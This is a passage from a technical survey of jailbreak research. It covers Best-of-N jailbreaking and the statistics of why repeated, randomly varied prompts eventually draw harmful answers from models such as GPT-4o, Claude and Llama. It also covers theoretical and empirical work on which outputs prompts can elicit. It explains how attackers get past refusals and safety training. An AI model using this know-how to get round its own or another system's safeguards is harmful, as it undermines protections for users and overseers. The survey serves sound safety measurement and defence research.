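Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench. They made small random changes to the letters of each request while keeping it readable. For models that accept images or sound, they varied how the written request looked or how a recording of it sounded. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers manually checked every answer it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

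| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Images, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When the researchers made each request once, without variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. A hundred variations got harmful answers to 41 percent of the requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent from GPT-4o, where they cost nine dollars. The attack also succeeded on 52 percent of the requests with a small Llama model protected by circuit breaking, and on 94 percent with an ordinary Llama model of the same size. According to the abstract of the conference version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the attack also gets past reasoning models like o1.

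The success rate rose smoothly with the number of tries N. For most models it roughly followed

−log(success rate) = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. The exponent b was similar for many models, while a varied widely. From the first 1,000 text variations, this formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though it underestimated the rate for the models that were easiest to break.

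### What repeated tries require

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^N.

At p = 10⁻⁴ and N = 10,000, this is 63 percent. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p tries.

The formula requires p to be above zero, but it does not require the model to update on its prompt. Treutlein gives the example of a model that ignores its prompt. No prompt can misalign such a model, but if it misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. Best-of-N jailbreaking therefore supports the broad wording of Wolf and colleagues' abstract, under which any behavior of nonzero probability can be brought out. It is not evidence that models are mixtures, that their components are distinguishable, or that longer prompts work better. Repeated sampling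 also does not change the behavior expectation, because later answers are no worse on average than earlier ones.

Making bad behavior rarer protects a model far better against repeated sampling than against the prompts in Theorem 1. Suppose that P− always produces bad answers, P+ never does, and α is one in a million. Without a misaligning prompt, an attacker needs about 690,000 tries for an even chance of one bad answer. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the prompt in Theorem 1 is nine sentences long. If α becomes a thousand times smaller, the number of tries rises to about 690 million, while the prompt grows to thirteen sentences.

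An attacker can also combine the two methods. As long as P− has little weight, N tries raise the chance of success about as much as log N nats of evidence would. In the same example, six sentences with two nats each give P− a weight of 14 percent, and the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is then 53 percent.

Hughes and colleagues tried such a combination on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A many-shot prompt with 100 examples succeeded on only 6.3 percent of the requests by itself. Adding it to the random variations cut the number of tries needed to succeed on 74 percent of them from about 6,000 to 274. A mixture would explain this result, but so would any other mechanism by which examples raise p.

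### Luck or better prompts?

Randomly varying a prompt helps an attacker more than resampling the same prompt. Hughes and colleagues compared random variations with sending the unchanged request 500 times. For text, the variations succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. The attack also worked at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Success rates for text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so the prompts supplied much of the useful randomness.

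When the researchers sent text variations that had worked once a second time, they got harmful answers about 30 percent of the time. If every variation had the same probability p of getting a harmful answer, say one in a thousand, a successful one would work again only one time in a thousand. So a few variations must be much more effective than the rest.

Some small changes to a prompt can thus greatly raise the chance of bad behavior, but probably not through the mechanism in Theorem 1. The researchers found no clear relationship between the changes and the content of the requests. Most garbled versions of a request also fail, which counts against the mixture explanation that garbled text is a sign of a disreputable author.

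Repeatedly sampling an unchanged request is a cleaner test of whether a behavior has nonzero probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open models 10,000 times, without any jailbreak. The table compares the results with a single answer in which the model always picked the most likely next token.

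| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Models therefore have a small but measurable chance of complying with many requests they usually refuse. The measured size of the effect depends on the judge, however. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report success on 63 percent of requests even if the model never misbehaved. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100 percent when the test only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50 percent when another model graded the answers, and to 42 percent in an informal manual review.

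Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt with no adversarial intent could change p by several orders of magnitude. This helps explain why randomly varying a prompt works better than resampling the same one.

### Where the power law comes from

If a request has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each try, the chance that all N tries fail is (1−p)^N, or about e^(−Np), which falls exponentially with N. In the Best-of-N jailbreaking data, however, the average over many requests followed a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request followed its own exponential curve. The average followed a power law because p varied so much between requests.

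The derivation is short. Let the density of requests with success probability p be about C·p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants. The share of requests still unbroken after many tries is then about

∫ e^(−Np)·C·p^(b−1) dp.

Substituting u = Np turns this into

C·N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b),

where Γ(b) stands for the remaining integral, which does not depend on N. Once the attack has broken most of the requests, −log(success rate) is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so it follows the same power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if the density has this form near zero.

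The table compares two sets of requests, each with an average p of 1 percent. In the last column, p equals 0.03u², with u spread evenly from 0 to 1, so b is 1/2.

| Tries | Still unbroken if every p is 1% | Still unbroken if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴²% | 5.1% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 1.6% |

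After 10,000 tries, most of the requests that have still not succeeded have a p below about one in 10,000. The same kind of averaging can produce a power law in many-shot jailbreaking when β varies between requests.

This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law allows. The attack broke every request within its budget, so no requests with p near zero slowed the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also found exponential curves and a power-law average when small models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems. The shape of a Best-of-N curve therefore reflects how difficulty varies across a set of tasks, and has no special connection to personas or ill-behaved components.

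Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the idea to predict success rates for larger numbers of tries. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of 100 tries per request. Its density near zero has the form that gives a power law. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for a simpler method that inserts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1−p)^N. The simpler method assigns zero chance of success to every request that resisted the first 100 tries. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a fitted distribution to predict success beyond the number of tries in the sample.

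A single-try test can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, random text variations did worse than a trained attack on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

If every request keeps at least some minimum chance m of a harmful answer, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts can't exceed (1−m)^N, so the average eventually falls exponentially too. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) derived a general formula that covers both exponential and power-law declines. They found an exponential decline for Llama 3.2 3B when they added optimized attack text to the requests, but a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to a power law under attack. They argue that a strong enough attack gives even the safest requests an appreciable chance of a harmful answer.

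### A trap with barriers

*Escaping Alignment*, a September 2026 paper by Marco Biroli, disputes the power law itself. It borrows a model from physics in which a particle escapes from a trap when random thermal motion carries it over a barrier. The chance that a given variation of a request produces a harmful answer is

p = e^(−A − H/T),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for all its variations. H is an extra barrier that each variation draws at random from an exponential distribution, and T is the sampling temperature. Requests differ in A and in the typical size of H. The model assumes that A, and the logarithm of the rate that sets the size of H, both follow bell curves across requests. Two averages, two spreads and one correlation therefore describe how a language model responds to the attack.

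Each request has an effective barrier E, equal to minus the log of its average p over variations of the request. The share of requests for which all N tries fail is the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over requests. This share follows an exact power law only if the number of requests with a high E falls like e^(−bE). In the trap model, E approximately follows a bell curve, which falls faster than that, so extremely hard requests are rarer than an exact power law requires. As N grows, the exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N.

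Biroli measured such a rise on a small Qwen model. The exponent was about 0.1 after two tries and passed 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries. The trap model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, was then used to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations. Its predictions were within a factor of about 1.2 for two Qwen models, while the beta distribution from Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 for one and 1.9 for the other.

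The paper offers another explanation for exponential endings. A benchmark contains a limited number of requests, and after enough tries almost all the remaining failures come from the hardest request, which has its own exponential curve. In Biroli's data, the exponential part began later when the benchmark contained more requests, as expected under this explanation. An exponential ending is therefore weak evidence that every possible request has some minimum p.

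The good fit does not show that language models contain barriers like those in physics. With one answer per variation, the success curve depends only on each request's average p, so any theory that gives E the same bell curve would predict the same success curve. Biroli has more direct evidence that variations matter. A linear probe of the model's internal state before it began to answer explained 69 percent of the differences in log p between variations of the same request.

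The study tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, although a check with altered letters gave a similar structure. The main automatic judge was unreliable. In a blind human audit, only 14 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. The fitted barriers changed with the judge, but the trap model still predicted the curves better than the beta distribution did.

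### Forecasting rare behavior

At large N, a Best-of-N curve depends on the requests with the smallest p. A developer preparing to release a model may care more about the largest p among all the prompts users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this largest p from a small test.

Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in ten has a p of about 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in a hundred has a p of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, the forecast is 10⁻² for a thousand prompts and 10⁻¹ for ten thousand. A developer who tested only a hundred prompts might see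 no bad answers but could already detect the trend from the largest values of p.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest values in a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the maximum among up to 90,000. Across four Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the data.

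Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is much easier to compute than the chance that the model gives any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Risk can also build up when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If users send 100,000 prompts and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is again 63 percent. But these forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would violate that assumption.

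Measuring a very small p directly would take a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues used activation steering to make a model misbehave more often, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one, which corrects for the steering on average. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and put more of the sampling effort into partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents direct estimates as complementary to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, because the direct estimates give the probability of an individual rare event.

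### Requests that never break

Hughes and colleagues suggested that, with enough tries, Best-of-N jailbreaking might get a harmful answer to any request, but their curves cannot establish this. Under stricter grading, as many as 43 of Biroli's 400 requests got no harmful answer in 10,000 variations, and Olmo 3 7B gave no harmful answer to 82 percent of the unchanged requests in 10,000 samples. If a request's chance p of getting a harmful answer on each try were 3 in 10,000, it would get none in 10,000 tries only 5 percent of the time, so p is probably smaller for most of the requests that got none. It could be one in 100,000, or it could be 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too small for any practical number of tries to produce a harmful answer.

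A fitted curve can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the earlier table, 5.1 percent of requests with varying p survive 10,000 tries. If another 1 percent of requests had a p of 10⁻⁶⁰, about 6 percent would survive, a difference of one or two requests on a benchmark of 159. Yet after ten million tries, nearly all the survivors would be from the extremely resistant group. Both the beta distribution and the trap model give every request a p above zero by assumption, so a good fit to either is no evidence that all requests are breakable in practice.

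Results for newer models are limited. Feng and colleagues found that 1,000 text variations jailbroke GPT-4.1-mini on 89 or 93 percent of HarmBench requests, depending on the judge. There seems to be no published Best-of-N curve for the strongest models of 2026. The closest results are in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, each in six fixed disguises. The attacks succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5.

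Putting such averages into the formula for repeated tries would be a mistake, because p may differ between requests. Fable 5 gave 17 confirmed harmful answers in 46,956 attempts. If p equaled that average for every request, 10,000 tries at each would get harmful answers to 97 percent of them. If only the requests that had already succeeded (at most 17) were vulnerable, further tries would never get harmful answers to more than 0.2 percent. Finding where the model lies between these extremes would require repeated attempts on each request.

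Refusing a request thousands of times is also poor evidence that a model is safe against the prompts in Theorem 1. If a model refuses a request 10,000 times in a row, a persistent component that always complies could have a weight of at most about 3 in 10,000 once the model has read the request. At β = 2 and ε = 0.1, six sentences of evidence would be enough to bring out a component with that weight. A hundred million refusals would lower the limit on the weight ten-thousandfold, but eleven sentences would still be guaranteed to be enough.

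## Elicitation results that do not assume a mixture

Nobody has shown that a real language model contains a persistent component with enough weight for Theorem 1 to guarantee a prompt that fits in the context window. Several groups have studied what inputs can elicit from a model without assuming the model is a mixture. Some prove results about what a network's architecture allows it to output, while others search for prompts or measure how much probability a model gives to harmful answers.

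### Networks that can produce any output

A function is surjective if every output has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, doubling is surjective because any y is twice y/2, but squaring is not, because no real number squares to −1. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether trained networks are surjective. If a network is surjective, some input produces even a harmful output, however the developer trained the network.

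Some networks fail this test, such as one whose weights are all zero, which gives the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call an architecture almost always surjective if the parameter settings that fail take up zero volume among all possible settings. They also allow exceptions among the outputs, again with zero volume. Training is random enough that it is very unlikely to end at a failing setting.

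Their main result is about Pre-LayerNorm, a standard way of building transformer layers. Layer normalization (LN) rescales a vector to a fixed size before the layer f processes it, and the network then adds the result to the original vector:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Because LN(x) has limited size, a continuous f can add only a limited amount to x. A one-dimensional analogy shows why this makes g surjective. Suppose f adds between −3 and +3, and the target is 10. At x = 7 the output is at most 10, and at x = 13 it is at least 10. The output changes continuously, so some x between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10.

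In more dimensions, the input for a target y must satisfy x = y − f(LN(x)). If f's output is never longer than M, the right-hand side maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and such a point is an input that produces y.

The proof works for any continuous f, even one that is not surjective. Softmax attention, the usual kind in language models, is not almost always surjective, and neither are two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU activation functions. Both become surjective inside Pre-LayerNorm. Retention, a simpler form of attention that omits the softmax, is almost always surjective even without Pre-LayerNorm.

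Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective function. To get an output z from two of them, we can choose a y that the second layer maps to z, then an x that the first layer maps to y. A GPT-style transformer is a stack of surjective Pre-LayerNorm layers, so the whole stack is surjective.

This result does not assume an ill-behaved component, but it has little to do with what a model has learned. An untrained network with random weights is surjective for the same reason, and so is a function that returns its input unchanged.

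### From vectors to prompts

The inputs and outputs in these proofs are sequences of vectors, not text. A model turns each token of a prompt into one vector from a fixed list, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3. The proofs may require a vector that is not on that list. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems therefore do not directly apply to prompt attacks.

The theorem also lets an attacker choose the vector at every position, and the network produces one output for each, whereas a chatbot writes one token, adds it to the text and continues from there. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that two steps of a simplified version of this process are never surjective. The network moves the vector at each position by at most some distance C. The first output becomes the input at the next position, so the second output must lie within C of the first.

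This negative result doesn't protect a chatbot, because it rules out pairs of vectors rather than pairs of words. To produce a given text, a model only has to give the right token the highest score at each step. Real models also feed back the chosen token's embedding instead of their raw output. Neither theorem determines which texts a prompt can elicit.

Jiang and Haghtalab searched for input vectors that would make GPT-2 produce 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random words. They succeeded for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. But they fitted a separate vector for each output token, so an attacker using this method would have to know the whole text and encode it piece by piece. The experiment is better evidence for another of their points, that a model's ability to output a text does not prove the text was in its training data.

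In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector for each text while leaving the model unchanged. Given this vector and the correct preceding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could predict 99 percent of the tokens in book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens.

Real tokens carry far less information than invented vectors. Even in a small Llama model, an input vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, while choosing one of 128,256 tokens provides only about 17 bits. Attackers can insert invented vectors only into a model they run themselves, which they could fine-tune instead.

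If a model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to one output, so the number of ordinary prompts limits the number of texts they can produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ texts of twenty tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁵⁰ of those texts.

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) extended this argument to vectors stored with finite precision. They proved that the maximum length up to which every text is reachable grows at most linearly with prompt length. Under a stronger assumption about precision, a transformer can produce only finitely many outputs, however long the prompt. Exact surjectivity therefore requires exact real numbers, which computers do not use.

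In tests with one to five trained vectors, success stayed high up to a critical text length and then fell sharply. This length grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, although the basic formula overestimated its growth by a factor of 8 to 20. These limits offer little safety, because most of the unreachable texts are gibberish and a finite set of outputs can still contain every harmful answer an attacker might want.

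### Prompts as control inputs

Control theory studies how inputs can steer a system toward a desired state. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply it to language models, with real tokens as the inputs. They fix a piece of text and let a controller put up to k tokens in front of it, but the model must generate the output. The reachable set contains every output the model produces for some such prompt when it always picks the most likely token.

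Their theorem gives a condition under which an output is out of reach, but it covers only a single self-attention layer. The fixed text contributes something to the layer's output, and part of that contribution may point away from the target. The prompt has to cancel this part. If its size at any position is d, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when

d > kγ,

where γ (unrelated to the badness bound in BEB) depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the prompt's vectors. With d = 12 and γ = 3, for example, the prompt needs at least four tokens. This is a lower bound on prompt length, whereas Theorem 1 gives a length that is always enough. The bound does not show that any text is out of reach for a complete model.

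The experiments used search algorithms to find prompts of up to ten tokens for Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. When a prompt was added to a Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, the searches found one that made the true next token the model's most likely output at least 97 percent of the time. For the 75 tokens that were most likely without the added prompt, the rate was at least 85 percent. For tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it was 46 percent on Falcon 7B. These rates are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that works.

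Among the tokens the searches could reach, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the prompt length required. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer prompt tokens. This supports the idea that rarity gives little protection, without assuming a mixture. But a single token is not a harmful answer, and the researchers left longer outputs to future work.

An earlier proof by Soatto and colleagues covered meanings instead of exact words. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) says the proof shows that any meaning is reachable in theory, but under strong assumptions and with probabilities that may be negligible in practice. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, treats edits to a model's parameters and activations as ways to steer it, in addition to prompts.

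*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) replaced exact text with measured attributes such as formality, which are closer to BEB's behavior score. They sample prompts from a chosen distribution and record which values of the attribute appear. If there are two possible values, safe and unsafe, their theorem requires 368 samples to be 95 percent sure of seeing every value that occurs at least 1 percent of the time. But an attacker doesn't sample from the tester's distribution, so the test could miss a rare prompt that always works.

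They found control to be fragile. When asked for stories of a given formality without being given examples, none of three small models could cover the full range within five turns. Including five examples in the first request was enough for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, but not for SmolLM3 3B. A better prompt than the ones the researchers tried might have succeeded.

### How much harmful probability a refusal hides

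Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, proposed measuring the probability of a harmful answer directly. For a prompt x and continuations y of L tokens, they define harmful reachability as

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every y that a judge labels harmful.

Despite its name, H is the probability of harm after one fixed prompt, not a measure of which outputs some prompt could elicit. Computing it exactly would require checking every possible continuation. Kapoor and colleagues built a tree that kept at most the two likeliest tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, leaving at most 256 continuations. Another language model judged each one, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Apart from errors by the judge, this method can only underestimate H, because it leaves out the discarded branches.

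The experiment used 100 harmful requests and four models. When the models picked the most likely token at each step, they refused every request. The table gives the measured probability of a harmful answer for the plain requests and for the most harmful of 18 jailbreak templates. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one template produced a harmful answer in ordinary sampling.

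| Model | Plain request | Most harmful template | Requests broken by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Even when it refused, Mistral therefore gave harmful output about fifty times the probability that Qwen did, yet templates raised Qwen's probability further. A low probability after a plain request is weak evidence about what a different prompt can elicit.

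If a harmful continuation scores −1 and any other scores +1, the behavior expectation is 1 − 2H. With the most harmful template, the average expectation for Qwen 2.5 7B is at most −0.81, while the estimate for Llama is +0.71. Ready-made templates therefore had roughly the effect on Qwen that Theorem 1 guarantees for mixtures, whether or not Qwen is one.

Eight tokens are often only the start of an answer, so the measure may partly reflect whether a model begins to comply. To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the measure and these judgments was between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest measured probability for each request raised the rate of harmful answers by a factor of 2.6 to 7.4 compared with choosing a template at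 random.

### Comparison with Behavior Expectation Bounds

| Work | Assumed of the model | What counts as the behavior | Prompt length | Is the input found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues (BEB) | A persistent, distinguishable component | Average score of the next sentence | A length that is always enough | The proof shows only that it exists; text from a stand-in worked in tests |
| Jiang and Haghtalab | Continuous layers with Pre-LayerNorm and exact arithmetic | Exact output vectors | One input vector for each output vector | Search found vectors for GPT-2, but not prompts |
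| Bhargava and colleagues | One attention layer for the theorem; no special structure for the tests | An exact layer output in the theorem; an exact next token in the tests | A minimum for one layer; up to 10 tokens in tests | Often found by search |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Access to token probabilities | Probability that a judge labels the continuation harmful | No bound | Yes, because they measure prompts they already have |

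None of the alternatives proves that some real prompt of limited length will make a complete model behave badly. The surjectivity theorem does not need the contested mixture assumption, but its inputs need not be real prompts. The experiments also avoid that assumption and do use real prompts, but their results apply only to the models and targets tested.

### Asking for a repetition

Suppose an attacker pastes a harmful text into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. If the model does, then some prompt produces the text, which is all that many existence claims require. But Jiang and Haghtalab note that the attacker already had the text.

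Models can fail even at repeating a string. When Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, the models copied short strings almost perfectly but failed abruptly beyond a length that differed between models.

BEB's definition of a misalignable model has the same loophole. The behavior score depends only on the next sentence, so a model that repeats any insult on request counts as fully misalignable, even if it never insults anyone otherwise. The prompts in the proof of Theorem 1 don't rely on this loophole, because the ill-behaved component continues them with a sentence of its own.

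Scoring only what an answer adds to the prompt would close the loophole. The proof would still work, since its bound holds for any score between −1 and +1, including one that depends on the prompt. But the ill-behaved component would then have to add something harmful after every prompt, an even stronger requirement than persistence.

Repetition can be harmful, though. Someone who wants a robot to make a dangerous movement may know the exact movement and lack only the means to carry it out. Jiang and Haghtalab consider surjectivity a more serious concern for robots, and prove a version of it for one common type of controller.

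An attacker may also know only the first few words of a compliant answer. If a prompt can force that opening, the model may go on to supply information the attacker did not have. Surjectivity guarantees nothing about that continuation, which depends on what the model learned and how it was trained to continue.
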